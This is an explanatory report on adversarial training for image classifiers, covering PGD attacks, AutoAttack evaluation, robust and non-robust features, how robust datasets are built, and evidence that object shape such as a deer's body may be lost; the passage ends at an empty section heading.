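# Training image classifiers on adversarially perturbed data: lost accuracy and lost shape information

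## What does training on adversarially perturbed images involve?

Adversarial training makes image classifiers harder to fool. Engineers slightly alter each training image in whatever way the current version of the classifier handles worst, then train on the altered images. This works within limits, but the resulting classifiers usually make more mistakes on unaltered images than classifiers with ordinary training do. A related method alters a whole collection of images once, so that little remains except the patterns that a hard-to-fool classifier uses, and then trains a new classifier on them in the ordinary way.

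### Classifiers, adversarial examples and budgets

An image classifier takes a picture as a list of numbers and returns one label from a fixed list. In a colour photograph, each pixel supplies three numbers (red, green and blue), each between 0 and 255. The classifiers in this report are neural networks, which are long chains of simple arithmetic with millions of adjustable numbers, called parameters and written θ. The network computes a probability for each label and returns the most probable one. Training adjusts θ to lower a loss, a number that is large when the network gives the correct label a low probability.

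Most of the experiments use either the CIFAR-10 or the ImageNet dataset. CIFAR-10 has 60,000 colour images, each 32 by 32 pixels, in ten classes such as airplane, deer and ship. ImageNet, in its usual version, has more than a million larger photographs in 1,000 classes.

An adversarial example is an image altered by a small, deliberately chosen change that makes a classifier mislabel it. Lecture notes from MIT show an image of a pig that a network labels an airliner after the addition of noise too faint to see, and they credit Szegedy and colleagues with first observing the effect in deep networks. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, explains part of the effect using a classifier that adds up weighted pixel values. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values. Suppose each has a weight of 0.01 and changes by 3% of its range. The score shifts by about 0.9 if all the changes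 push it the same way, but typically by less than 0.02 if their directions are random, because most of them cancel.

The perturbation budget, ε, is the largest change allowed to an image. It is measured with a norm, which combines the changes to individual values into one number. The l-infinity norm is the largest change to any single value. Researchers rescale pixel values to run from 0 to 1, so an l-infinity budget of 8/255 lets every red, green or blue value move by up to 8 of its 255 levels. A value of 120 can become anything from 112 to 128, and all 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image can move that far at once. The l2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so it limits their combined size. With an l2 budget of 0.5, an attacker can change every value in a CIFAR-10 image by a little over 2 levels, or change a single value by 127 levels.

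These two budgets are the usual ones for CIFAR-10, and l-infinity 4/255 is the usual one for ImageNet. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) set them in *RobustBench*, a public leaderboard of robust classifiers, on the principle that no allowed change should alter an image's true label to a human viewer.

### How to search for a harmful perturbation

The standard search is projected gradient descent, or PGD. It needs full access to the network and runs as follows.

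1. Start from the image, or from a random point within the budget around it.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, which shows for each value whether raising or lowering it would increase the loss.
3. Move every value by a small fixed step in the harmful direction.
4. Return any value that has left the budget to the nearest permitted one (this is the projection).
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4.

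For the l-infinity norm, one round is

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\left(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\right)\right),$$

where $x^t$ is the image after $t$ rounds, $y$ its correct label, $L$ the loss, $\alpha$ the step size and $\Pi$ the projection. Take the pixel value of 120 again, with a budget of 8 levels and steps of 2. If the search starts at 125 and the gradient favours a brighter pixel, the value goes to 127, then to 129, and the projection puts it back at 128.

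Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that a classifier labels correctly, and robust accuracy is the share it still labels correctly under a stated attack and perturbation budget. Robust accuracy has to be reported with the attack used because it varies from one attack to another. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017), which made PGD the standard tool for adversarial training, reported 87.3% clean accuracy for a CIFAR-10 network. At a budget of 8/255, the same network's robust accuracy was 56.1% under a single-step attack, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and 45.8% under twenty.

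A failed attack doesn't prove that no harmful perturbation exists, so robust accuracy measured with attacks is an upper bound on the true figure. Computing the true figure is generally infeasible because, as Croce and colleagues note, the problem is NP-hard even for networks with a single layer.

Croce and Hein (2020) showed how loose the bound can get in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*. They traced failures of PGD to its fixed step size and to the usual loss, cross-entropy, whose gradient shrinks to zero when a network is extremely confident. On one CIFAR-10 network, almost every entry of the gradient was zero, so PGD had no direction to follow. Dividing all the class scores by a constant made the attack work again without changing any of the network's answers.

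Croce and Hein's remedy was AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that has since become the common test. The first two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, one using cross-entropy and the other a loss that doesn't change when the model's scores are rescaled. The third, FAB, looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the model's answer. The fourth, Square Attack, tries random changes and uses the model's scores but not its gradients. Each attack runs only on the images that the model still classifies correctly after the earlier attacks. Croce and Hein tested 49 published models and found a lower robust accuracy than the original papers had reported for all but one, with a gap of more than 10 percentage points for 13 of them. One model fell from a reported 31.4% to zero. Adversarially trained models held up much better. A CIFAR-10 model from Mądry and colleagues, for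 example, fell from 47.04% to 44.04%. A robust accuracy measured with PGD alone is therefore probably somewhat too high, and comparing it with another model's AutoAttack figure can be very misleading.

### The two training objectives

Standard training looks for the parameters that make the average loss as small as possible on images as they come:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\left[L(\theta, x, y)\right].$$

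Here $D$ is the source of image-label pairs and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over it. Adversarial training puts a maximisation inside the average:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\left[\max_{\delta\in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right].$$

The set $S$ contains every perturbation $\delta$ within the budget. The inner maximum is an attack that finds the perturbation that raises the loss most for this image and these parameters. The outer minimum is training, which adjusts the parameters to keep the loss low even on the perturbed image. The label $y$ stays the same throughout. Mądry and colleagues valued this min-max form because it sets a goal covering all attacks within the budget. If the inner maximum is small for an image, then no permitted perturbation of that image makes the network misclassify it.

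Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly, so training uses PGD to approximate the solution. For each batch of images, the training program runs PGD against the current parameters, then makes one ordinary update using the perturbed images in place of the originals. Danskin's theorem justifies this procedure when the loss is smooth and the inner problem is solved exactly. Neither condition holds for real networks, but Mądry and colleagues found that the loss on perturbed images still fell steadily.

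Each time the same photograph comes up in training, the parameters have changed, and the program computes a new perturbation from a new random start. With the seven PGD steps used on CIFAR-10, every update takes about eight passes through the network, compared with one in standard training. Searches that use less computation can fail. Networks trained on single-step perturbations with the same size limit overfitted to those perturbations and had no resistance to PGD.

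### Robust and non-robust features

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) provides the most influential vocabulary for explaining why the two objectives would produce classifiers that differ in more than how cautious they are. It defines a feature as any function $f$ that turns an image into a number, such as a measure of how furry the picture looks. The paper gives its definitions for two classes, labelled $y = +1$ and $y = -1$, and rescales each feature to have mean zero and variance one.

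A feature is useful if it agrees with the label on average, that is, if for some $\rho > 0$

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\left[y\cdot f(x)\right] \ge \rho.$$

It is a robust feature if the agreement survives the worst perturbation within the budget, so that for some $\gamma > 0$

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\left[\inf_{\delta\in\Delta(x)} y\cdot f(x+\delta)\right] \ge \gamma.$$

Here, inf is the lowest value that any allowed perturbation can produce, and $\Delta(x)$ is the set of perturbations allowed for image $x$. A useful non-robust feature meets the condition for usefulness but not the one for robustness, for any $\gamma \ge 0$. It predicts the label on clean images, but an attacker can perturb the images to make it negatively correlated with the label.

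In an invented example, a dataset has equal numbers of deer (labeled +1) and ships (labeled −1), and each image has two features that equal either +1 or −1. The object's outline agrees with the label on 90 images in 100, so its expected product with the label is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. A faint pixel pattern agrees on 98 in 100, which gives 0.98 − 0.02 = 0.96. Both features are useful, but the pattern is more useful than the outline.

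Suppose an attacker can shift the outline reading by at most 0.3 but can replace the pattern with its opposite in any image, because the pattern changes brightness by only a few levels. In the worst case, the outline scores 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5 and the pattern scores −1, so the outline is a robust feature and the pattern is a non-robust one. A classifier that follows the pattern has 98% clean accuracy and 0% robust accuracy. One that follows the outline has 90% clean accuracy and 90% robust accuracy, because a shift of 0.3 never changes the sign of the outline reading.

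The standard and adversarial objectives favor different features. In the simplest loss in Ilyas and colleagues, the negative of the label times a weighted sum of the features, let the outline have weight $w$ and the pattern $1-w$. The standard loss is $-(0.8w + 0.96(1-w))$, which is lowest with all the weight on the pattern. The adversarial loss is $-(0.5w - (1-w))$, which is lowest with all the weight on the outline. Standard training favors features that predict the label, whether or not they survive perturbation. Moving the weight from the pattern to the outline lowers clean accuracy by eight points in this toy case. For real models, *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) puts the average gap to standard models of the same or a similar design at 3.5 to 17.5 points, depending on the dataset and budget.

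### Perturbing afresh and rewriting once

If non-robust features are the problem, another approach is to remove them from the training data. Ilyas and colleagues created a robust dataset by using an adversarially trained network to rewrite each CIFAR-10 training image, keeping the features that network uses. They made a non-robust dataset the same way, but with a network that had standard training.

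Training on a robust dataset differs from adversarial training, though people often confuse the two, partly because the literature uses "training on robust data" loosely. Adversarial training keeps updating the perturbations, choosing them to raise the loss under the network's current parameters. A robust dataset is made by rewriting the images before training begins, and the rewritten images are not attacks. A new network trained on them minimises the standard objective, with no inner maximisation, and any robustness it gains comes from the content of the images. Adversarial training also keeps the original photographs and adds perturbations to them, whereas no network trained on the robust dataset can recover information lost in the rewriting.

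A finding about robust datasets need not hold for adversarial training. Questions about robust datasets include whether parts of an object have vanished from the training images and how well a network performs after standard training on them. The size and causes of the drop in clean accuracy mostly concern adversarial training, as do changes in the use of shape and background and attempts to repair the method with a modified loss function. Zhao, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *What Do Deep Nets Learn?*, separated the two by comparing four networks of the same design on CIFAR-10. Three had standard training, on the original, robust and non-robust datasets, and the fourth had adversarial training on the original images.

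### Shape, texture and background

A photograph of a deer contains several kinds of evidence for the label "deer". Shape is the outline of the animal and the arrangement of its parts. Texture is the surface pattern, here the fur, which can be visible in a small patch that shows no outline. Background is everything outside the animal, and a background cue is anything in it that helps predict the label, as water does for a ship.

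None of these exactly matches the division into robust and non-robust features. The definitions in Ilyas and colleagues refer only to a label and a set of allowed perturbations, not to objects or human judgement. A broad stretch of blue water is still blue after every pixel has changed by 8 levels, so it can be a robust feature for "ship" even though it isn't part of the ship. A deer's thin legs or the grain of its coat may differ from the surroundings by only a few levels, in which case an attacker can erase them. People would want a classifier to use the legs and would be wary of one that relied on the water, but a limit on how much each pixel can change may favour the water.

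Zhao and colleagues searched for the pixels that best represented each class in two networks, both given standard training, one on the robust dataset and the other on the original images. The network trained on the robust dataset showed less background noise, for instance in the airplane class, but the deer's entire body was missing from the image for its class. They warned that networks trained on such data might generalise poorly in real use, and suggested regularised adversarial training, which adds a term to the training loss, to help networks learn robust shape features. Five years later, the 2026 monograph by a different Zhao still listed as an open question whether robust training can avoid losing useful non-robust features.

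## How is a robust dataset made, and what does the method leave out?

The deer without a body came from a network trained on a robust dataset, and the way such a dataset is made gives good reason to expect losses of that kind. Each new image keeps only the features that one particular network extracts from the original photograph, and the rest comes from an unrelated picture.

### Rewriting an image

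Ilyas and colleagues start with an adversarially trained network, C. For CIFAR-10, they use a 50-layer network, ResNet-50, trained against seven-step PGD with an l2 budget of 0.5. Its final layer computes a weighted sum of the penultimate layer's outputs for each class, and the network predicts the class with the highest sum. The list of these outputs for an image $x$ is its representation, $g(x)$, which holds everything about the image that can affect the prediction. They treat each number in the list as one feature and write $F_C$ for the whole set.

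For every training image $x$ with label $y$, the procedure is as follows.

1. Pick another training image, $x_0$, at random and without regard to the label of $x$. This is the first version of the new image, $x_r$.
2. Compute $g(x_r)$ and its distance from $g(x)$.
3. Change the pixels of $x_r$ by a step of fixed l2 length in the direction that shrinks the distance fastest.
4. Return any pixel value that has left the range from 0 to 1 to the nearest end of it.
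5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, then store $x_r$ with the label $y$.

The objective is

$$\min_{x_r}\; \lVert g(x_r) - g(x)\rVert_2 .$$

The search changes only the pixels and keeps the network's parameters fixed. On CIFAR-10 it takes 1,000 steps of length 0.1. On Restricted ImageNet, a version of ImageNet with nine broad animal classes such as dog, bird and insect, it takes 2,000 steps of length 1. No perturbation budget limits the total change to an image. Two CIFAR-10 images can be at most about 55 apart in the l2 norm, and 1,000 steps of 0.1 can cover a distance of 100, so the step limit alone would not stop the search from turning any image into any other.

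How much the search changes the starting image $x_0$ depends on the network. Changes too small to see can greatly shift the representation of a network with standard training, so the search can reach its goal while leaving $x_0$ looking almost the same. An adversarially trained network's representation is harder to shift, so the search has to change the image substantially. Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021), in *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*, ran the procedure with source networks trained at several perturbation budgets and found that the smaller the budget, the more the result looked like $x_0$.

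Ilyas and colleagues also tried starting from random noise, which took 10,000 steps instead of 1,000. The robust images made this way still resembled the originals, and networks trained on them had nearly the same clean accuracy as with the image start. The main difference is in the parts the search doesn't change, which are unrelated to the label in both cases. They are remnants of another real photograph with an image start and speckle with a noise start.

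### Why information disappears

Ilyas and colleagues wanted a dataset in which the features that C uses are exactly as useful as before and all others are useless. Write $\rho(f)$ for the average of $y\cdot f(x)$ over the original data, and $\rho_R(f)$ for the same average over the robust dataset. The two conditions are then

$$\rho_R(f)=\rho(f)\ \text{ for every } f \text{ in } F_C, \qquad \rho_R(f)=0\ \text{ for every other } f.$$

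Matching $g(x_r)$ to $g(x)$ satisfies the first condition, and the random start satisfies the second. If the search doesn't affect a feature $f$, then $f(x_r)$ equals $f(x_0)$. Since $x_0$ is independent of $y$, the average of $y\cdot f(x_0)$ is the average of $y$ times the average of $f(x_0)$, which is zero because the paper scales its features to have mean zero.

The invented dataset has equal numbers of deer and ships, and the outline's correlation with the label is 0.8. A second feature, the torso, is +1 if the picture contains a brown torso and −1 if it doesn't. It agrees with the label on 95 images in 100, so its correlation with the label is 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9. Suppose $g$ responds to the outline and ignores the torso, and someone rewrites 200 deer photographs. Each new image has the same outline value as its original, but its torso value comes from its starting image. About 100 of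 the starting images show deer and 100 show ships. A torso is visible in 95 of the deer images, and 5 of the ship images contain something that passes for one, so 100 of the 200 new "deer" images contain a torso. Rewriting 200 ship photographs also gives 100 images with torsos. The outline's correlation with the label is still 0.8, but the torso's has fallen from 0.9 to zero.

The new dataset has as many torsos as the old one, but they are spread evenly over both labels, so they don't help a network trained on it predict the label. The same happens with ten classes, where one starting image in ten has the right label by chance.

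The method keeps the features that the source network uses, which may not include every robust feature. For example, a deer's torso can be a large, high-contrast patch that survives every perturbation within the budget. But if the source network can classify deer accurately from their heads and legs, its penultimate layer may barely represent the torso, and the rewriting then removes the torso's connection with the label. The name "robust dataset" is therefore slightly misleading, because the dataset keeps only the features that one robust network learned.

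Springer and colleagues showed fairly directly that the source network determines what survives the rewriting, by rewriting the CIFAR-10 test images instead of the training images. An adversarially trained network scored 86.5% both on the ordinary test set and on images rewritten with a source network trained at the same budget. On images rewritten with a standard network, it scored 9.93%, about the same as guessing. The gap between the two source networks was much smaller on ImageNet-9, a low-resolution dataset with the same nine animal classes, where the corresponding scores were 82.9%, 51.7% and 44.1%.

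The method depends on features outside $F_C$ staying as they were in $x_0$ while the search changes the pixels, which Ilyas and colleagues state as an assumption. The objective doesn't enforce this, because nobody has a list of those features. The assumption is also unlikely to hold exactly, since different features depend on the same pixels. A small pixel change $\Delta$ shifts a feature $f$ by about $\nabla f\cdot\Delta$, which is zero only if $\Delta$ is perpendicular to the direction in which $f$ is most sensitive. In the deer example, drawing an outline means darkening pixels along the edge of where a torso would be. If that moves the torso reading by 0.1 towards the correct label on average, its correlation with the label ends at 0.1 instead of zero.

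### Three control datasets

Whether rewritten images make a new network more robust depends on the source network. Ilyas and colleagues tested this with the non-robust dataset, which was made using a source network with standard training. Most of its images look like $x_0$ but carry the label of $x$, so they seem mislabelled to a person. A new network trained on them reached 87.7% clean accuracy on the ordinary test set, but its robust accuracy was 0.8% at an l2 budget of 0.25 and zero at 0.5. Other network designs gave the same pattern, which is evidence against the images merely encoding the source network's parameters. The starting image matters more here than for the robust dataset. When it was noise, clean accuracy was only 45.6%, possibly because the resulting images were too unlike photographs.

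The other two controls use a simpler construction. Take a training image $x$, choose a new label $t$, and use PGD to find a small perturbation that makes a standard network C answer $t$:

$$x_{adv} = \arg\min_{\lVert x'-x\rVert\le\varepsilon} L_C(x', t).$$

For CIFAR-10, Ilyas and colleagues used 100 steps of length 0.1 and limited the total perturbation to an l2 norm of 0.5. They stored each perturbed image with the label $t$, trained a new network on these images, and tested it on unaltered images with their true labels.

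In the first version, $t$ is random. A photograph of a deer might be labelled "truck" or "frog", and the only intended link between picture and label is a perturbation that people can barely see. In the second version, $t$ is always the next class in the list, so every deer is labelled "dog" and every ship "truck". This version is a harder test because the visible content now predicts the training label perfectly, and a network that learned to rely on it would call deer dogs in the test set and score about zero.

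Springer and colleagues repeated both experiments, as did Crawford, Khanna and colleagues in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026). The table gives accuracy on unaltered test images. Random guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10 and about 11% on the nine-class sets.

| Study and dataset | Original training data | Random new labels | Fixed new labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ilyas and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 95.3% | 63.3% | 43.7% |
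| Ilyas and colleagues, Restricted ImageNet | 96.6% | 87.9% | 64.4% |
| Springer and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 94.1% | 46.8% | 21.9% |
| Springer and colleagues, ImageNet-9 | 94.8% | 49.2% | 38.3% |
| Crawford and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 94.1% | 62.0% | 33.4% |

Every score is well above chance, so the basic result holds. The size of the effect varies, especially with fixed labels, where CIFAR-10 scores range from 22% to 44%.

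Another check supports the intended reading. When Ilyas and colleagues built the sets with an adversarially trained network instead of a standard one, accuracy on the true labels fell to 25.2% for the random-label set and 5.8% for the fixed-label set. Perturbations within the budget seldom change an adversarially trained network's predictions, so they add little to the image that predicts the new label. The network trained on this fixed-label set instead learned the visible content, and it scored 65.5% on a test set with labels shifted in the same way. The network trained on the fixed-label set built with the standard network scored only 16.2% on the shifted labels and 43.7% on the true ones.

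### What the discarded cues are worth

The robust dataset is meant to exclude the patterns that these relabelled sets isolate. A network that learns from little else can raise its accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 10% to over 60%, so these patterns are evidence of what a photograph shows, at least for photographs from the same source. Removing them should reduce clean accuracy somewhat.

Most images contain several cues for the same label, so a network trained without the faint ones can usually rely on the visible ones. A network trained on the robust dataset still has about 85% clean accuracy, so 63.3% is not the amount lost. The relabelled sets also don't measure features like the torso in the example, which are robust but which the source network ignores. The robust dataset discards those features too, and none of the three controls measures how useful they were.

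The finding also holds for medical images. In *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*, Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026) ran the random-label test on five sets of small medical images, using an l-infinity budget of 4/255. They measured balanced accuracy, which gives each class equal weight however common it is. On PathMNIST, a set of tissue images, the network trained on relabelled images reached 59.24%, compared with 11% for guessing. On chest X-rays with and without pneumonia, it reached 81.62%, compared with 50% for guessing. When they blurred the test images, added noise or altered them in similar ways, accuracy was only slightly above guessing on every set except the X-rays. The faint patterns were therefore useful mainly when the test images resembled the training images.

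Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, doubt that non-robust features should be called useful. They trained networks on robust and non-robust datasets with three methods that learn from images without labels, then fitted a simple classifier to the features each network had learned. They divided each score by the same method's score on the original images. Across these three methods and ordinary labelled training, the lowest ratio on CIFAR-10 was 0.791 for the robust dataset and 0.307 for the non-robust one. On Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes, the lowest ratios were 0.672 and 0.134. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one way of training.

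That is a good reason not to treat the discarded patterns as general knowledge about deer or ships. It matters less for explaining a drop in clean accuracy, because the classifiers that lose accuracy also have ordinary labelled training. The result may also partly reflect the rewriting, which preserves the features its source network uses. Li and colleagues made a non-robust dataset from noise with a network trained by contrastive learning, one of the label-free methods. On that dataset, contrastive learning reached 60.0% accuracy and labelled training only 18.7%.

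### Robust feature leakage

The random-label experiment has a flaw that its authors had foreseen. A perturbation towards "cat" can slightly shift robust features towards "cat" as well as non-robust ones, and a network can learn from a slight shift repeated over thousands of images. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), in *Discussion and Author Responses*, give the example of a feature that equals 1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and an attack that can change it by at most 0.1. The feature is robust. Random relabelling reduces its correlation with the label to zero, but the attack can then make the correlation slightly positive again.

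Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, estimated the size of this effect. He took ten features from a robust linear classifier for CIFAR-10, simple enough that he could verify their robustness mathematically, and trained a linear classifier on the relabelled images using only these features. With random labels, it scored 23.5% on the ordinary test set. Goh compared this with a total of 88%, which is the 2019 paper's figure for Restricted ImageNet; its figure for CIFAR-10 is 63.3%. Guessing gives 10%, so leaked robust features can account for 13.5 of the 53.3 points above chance, or about a quarter. Goh calls his figure a weak lower bound because a deep network might extract more from robust features than a linear classifier does.

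With fixed labels the same test gave 6.81%, below chance. Leakage cannot help there, because the visible content of a deer relabelled as a dog still indicates "deer" far more strongly than a small perturbation can indicate "dog". Engstrom and colleagues reply that they designed the fixed-label set for this reason, and Goh agrees that it is more reliable. The 43.7% is therefore better evidence for useful non-robust features than the 63.3%, although later studies have had the most trouble matching it.

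Wallace's *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data* (2019) showed that a network can learn from wrong labels without the perturbations. He trained a network briefly, to 63.1% test accuracy, had it label the CIFAR-10 training images, and kept only the 18,768 it got wrong. A new network trained on these unperturbed, mislabelled images reached 49.7% on the ordinary test set. Wallace argues that the wrong labels pass on what the first network had learned, and that the relabelled sets of perturbed images work the same way. Engstrom and colleagues accept most of this. If a half-trained network labels a horse on grass a frog, a new network can learn from that error to associate green backgrounds with frogs, which is often correct. But they reply that copied features produce an accurate network only if those features are useful on real images, which was the original claim.

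Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, found perturbations from which networks learn nothing useful. He searched for changes that fool one network but leave the answers of ten similar networks correct, then built a fixed-label set from them. Networks trained on this set scored 2.5% or 2.8% on the true labels, depending on the norm. The theory is therefore limited as an account of adversarial examples, since not all of them exploit useful features. The evidence for useful non-robust features mostly stands, because his ordinary PGD perturbations still gave 33.2% with an l2 budget and 23.7% with an l-infinity one. In the l-infinity case, however, the network scored higher on the shifted labels, at 40.4%, which shows that networks don't always learn more from non-robust features than from visible content.

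### Non-robust features left in the robust dataset

Non-robust features can also leak into the robust dataset, if rewriting an image disturbs features outside $F_C$. Springer and colleagues tested for this with their rewritten CIFAR-10 test images. A network trained on the random-label set should depend almost entirely on non-robust features, so it should do no better than chance on images where only robust features are informative. It scored between 21% and 23% on the sets made with adversarially trained sources. Networks trained on the fixed-label set, which rules out Goh's kind of leakage, scored 11% to 14% on CIFAR-10 and 22% to 24% on ImageNet-9. Chance is 10% on CIFAR-10 and about 11% on ImageNet-9, so the ImageNet-9 result is the stronger evidence of leakage.

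Springer and colleagues explain this by saying that many non-robust features, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers, are small pieces of robust ones, so redrawing the animal brings them back too. *Transferring Adversarial Robustness Through Robust Representation Matching* (2022) draws a similar conclusion from the observation that networks trained on the rewritten images resist only small perturbations.

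To study how attacks on such a network succeed, Crawford and colleagues trained four more networks in the same way from different random starting parameters, and checked whether a perturbation that fooled the first also changed the average output of the other four. If it did, the perturbation had probably altered a feature of the data and not just exploited a quirk of one network. At an l-infinity budget of 8/255, fewer than 10% of the successful attacks left the other networks' outputs nearly unchanged. They then used the network trained on the robust dataset as the source for a second round of rewriting. The new images mostly resembled their starting images, as they do in a non-robust dataset. An adversarially trained network classifies the first-round images by robust features, but a new network with standard training could still classify the same images by their fragile details.

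## Which parts of objects and backgrounds are lost from a robust dataset?

The evidence that a deer's body can be lost from a robust dataset comes from one comparison, in which Zhao and colleagues searched four trained networks for the pixels that best represented each class. The resulting pictures make the loss plausible but don't establish it, because they show which pixels a network responds to, and a network can ignore things that its training images contain.

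### The search for one pattern per class

Many tools for explaining a classifier highlight the pixels that mattered in one photograph. Zhao and colleagues instead looked for a single set of pixels per class that works on many photographs. To find the pattern for "deer", they take a canvas $x_c$, which is the image that supplies the pixels, and a mask $m$, which gives every pixel position a number between 0 and 1. They then paste the masked canvas onto an image $x_n$ from another class, such as a ship:

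$$\tilde{x} = m\odot x_c + (1-m)\odot x_n .$$

Here $\odot$ means multiplying pixel by pixel. Where the mask is 1 the mixture shows the canvas, and where it is 0 it shows the ship. The search leaves the network's parameters alone and adjusts the mask to minimise

$$-\log f_y(\tilde{x}) + \alpha\lVert m\rVert_1 ,$$

where $f_y$ is the probability that the network gives to the target class $y$. The first term is the usual cross-entropy loss, which falls as the network becomes more confident that the mixture is a deer. The second is an L1 penalty, which adds up the mask values and so charges for every pixel used, at a price set by $\alpha$. At the end, they keep only the pixels with the highest mask values, up to a fixed share of the image. A CIFAR-10 image has 1,024 pixels, so a 5% pattern has about 51 of them and a 10% pattern about 102.

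The experiments used four kinds of canvas: a photograph from the target class, a photograph from another class, a plain white image and random noise. The choice of canvas greatly affects how the pattern looks, because a deer photograph can supply real fur and legs, while a white canvas can supply only a white silhouette.

A pattern's predictive power, which tests whether the pattern affects the network's classification, is how reliably the network predicts the target class when the pattern is pasted onto other images, on a scale from 0 to 1. For networks with standard training on CIFAR-10, predictive power averaged 0.591 for 5% patterns and 0.875 for 10% patterns. An accurate network seldom classifies an unaltered ship as a deer, so almost all of this effect comes from the pasted pixels.

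### Patterns from four networks

Zhao and colleagues used 10% patterns to compare their four CIFAR-10 ResNet-50s. Three had standard training, one each on the original, non-robust and robust datasets, and the fourth had adversarial training.

The network trained on the original photographs produced abstract shapes with some texture. With the robust dataset, the airplane's pattern became cleaner because the scattered pixels around the plane disappeared. For the deer, the whole body disappeared as well. The adversarially trained network produced clear shapes for its classes, though they were simpler than those from standard training.

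From this they inferred that rewriting the images removes useful content along with the noise, and that adversarial training removes less of that content. They conjectured that the loss might harm generalisation in the real world, but did not test any of the networks on photographs from another source or on deer whose heads were hidden. They reported predictive power for only one of the four networks, the one with standard training on ordinary photographs. The missing figures are needed to interpret a deer pattern that has no body, which is a fair picture of what a network uses to recognise deer if it makes the network classify 90% of ships as deer, but mostly the result of a failed search if it does so for only 20%.

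### What the search leaves out

A 10% pattern is too small to include a whole animal. A deer's torso 14 pixels wide and 8 pixels high would take 112 pixels, which is already over the limit. The search can therefore keep only some parts of a deer, and there are at least two reasons it can leave out the torso even when the network responds to it.

One reason parts of an object are lost is the penalty on each pixel the search keeps. In an invented example, the head, antlers and legs of a deer take up 100 pixels and bring the probability of "deer" to 0.90, and another 60 pixels of torso would raise it to 0.95. Adding the torso would lower the cross-entropy term by 0.054, from 0.105 to 0.051. With a penalty of 0.001 per pixel, it would also raise the penalty term by 0.060, which is more than the reduction in cross-entropy, so the search leaves the torso out.

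The search also looks for pixels that override another image. CIFAR-10 includes a horse class, and a brown torso fits a horse about as well as a deer. Antlers distinguish a deer from a horse, so an antler pixel probably counts for more than a torso pixel. The same network might rely heavily on the torso in a real photograph of a deer standing in grass, where no other image has to be overridden.

When Zhao and colleagues also learned the canvas instead of fixing it in advance, the deer pattern for a network with standard training on ordinary photographs showed only antlers. Those photographs show deer with bodies, so a pattern without a body is weak evidence that the training images lack bodies.

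Still, the allowance and the penalty apply to all four networks in the comparison, so they don't explain why the body disappeared for the robust dataset in particular. The rewriting may have removed the body, but the difference may also be due to chance variation between networks, or the network may not use a body that its training images do contain.

### Chance differences between networks

Results in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies* (Carter, Jain and colleagues, 2020) suggest that the pixels a network relies on depend partly on chance. The researchers removed pixels from CIFAR-10 test images, each time taking the pixel whose removal reduced the network's confidence least, until 5% were left. A ResNet-18 network still classified 94.8% of these remnants correctly, while four people shown similar remnants of 100 images classified 19.2% correctly. A second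 ResNet-18, trained on the same data from a different random start, classified only 25.8% of the first network's remnants correctly.

So a network can have many small sets of pixels that are each enough for a confident answer, and which of them works best varies from one training run to the next. Like networks trained in the standard way, an adversarially trained network gave confident answers on remnants that mean nothing to people. A pattern from Zhao and colleagues has to work when pasted onto many images, which probably makes it less arbitrary than a remnant of a single image. But with one network per training set, we can't tell how much the deer would change if the network were retrained. Five runs on each dataset would settle this with fairly little compute.

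The remnants also contain information about the label. New ResNet-18 networks trained only on the 5% remnants reached 95.0% accuracy on the matching remnants of test images, compared with 51.3% for networks trained and tested on random 5% selections. A part can therefore become invisible to people while enough scattered pixels remain for a classifier to do well.

### A network is a poor witness to its dataset

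A new network trained on a robust dataset doesn't have to use the features that the images were built to preserve. The second round of rewriting by Crawford and colleagues suggested that such a network relies on fragile details instead. Their explanation is that features depend on how a network processes the image as well as on the dataset. By that account, if a body is missing from the network's pattern, the images may lack a useful body, or they may contain one but the network learned something easier.

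The images in the robust dataset are better evidence, and anyone can look at them. Ilyas and colleagues printed a random sample and noted that the dataset contains less information than the original training set, but they didn't say which parts of objects were lost. Torsos in the images labelled "deer" are evidence that deer bodies were kept only if they are more common there than under other labels, because torsos left over from the starting images can appear under any label.

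### Backgrounds

The airplane pattern is cleaner because scattered pixels outside the plane disappeared from it, which doesn't show that the rewriting removes backgrounds. Blue sky, like the water behind a ship, is a broad patch of colour that survives small perturbations. Carter and colleagues suggest that such colours are why people did better than chance on images with 95% of the pixels missing, since blue points to an airplane, a ship or a bird. The pattern search gains little from including sky, because sky alone doesn't separate those three classes, so we can infer almost nothing about the dataset from the absence of sky in a pattern.

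Backgrounds may survive the rewriting, because the method keeps what an adversarially trained source network uses, and such networks seem to rely relatively more on backgrounds. In *A Comprehensive Study of Image Classification Model Sensitivity*, Moayeri, Pope and colleagues (2022) added random noise either to the object or to everything around it. Adversarially trained ResNets were less sensitive to noise on the object, relative to noise on the background, than ResNets with standard training. If the source network for a robust dataset behaves the same way, the dataset should preserve the water behind a ship well, possibly better than parts of the ship. This is only a prediction for CIFAR-10, since the study used large ImageNet photographs and did not examine rewritten datasets.

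### Indirect checks from class accuracies

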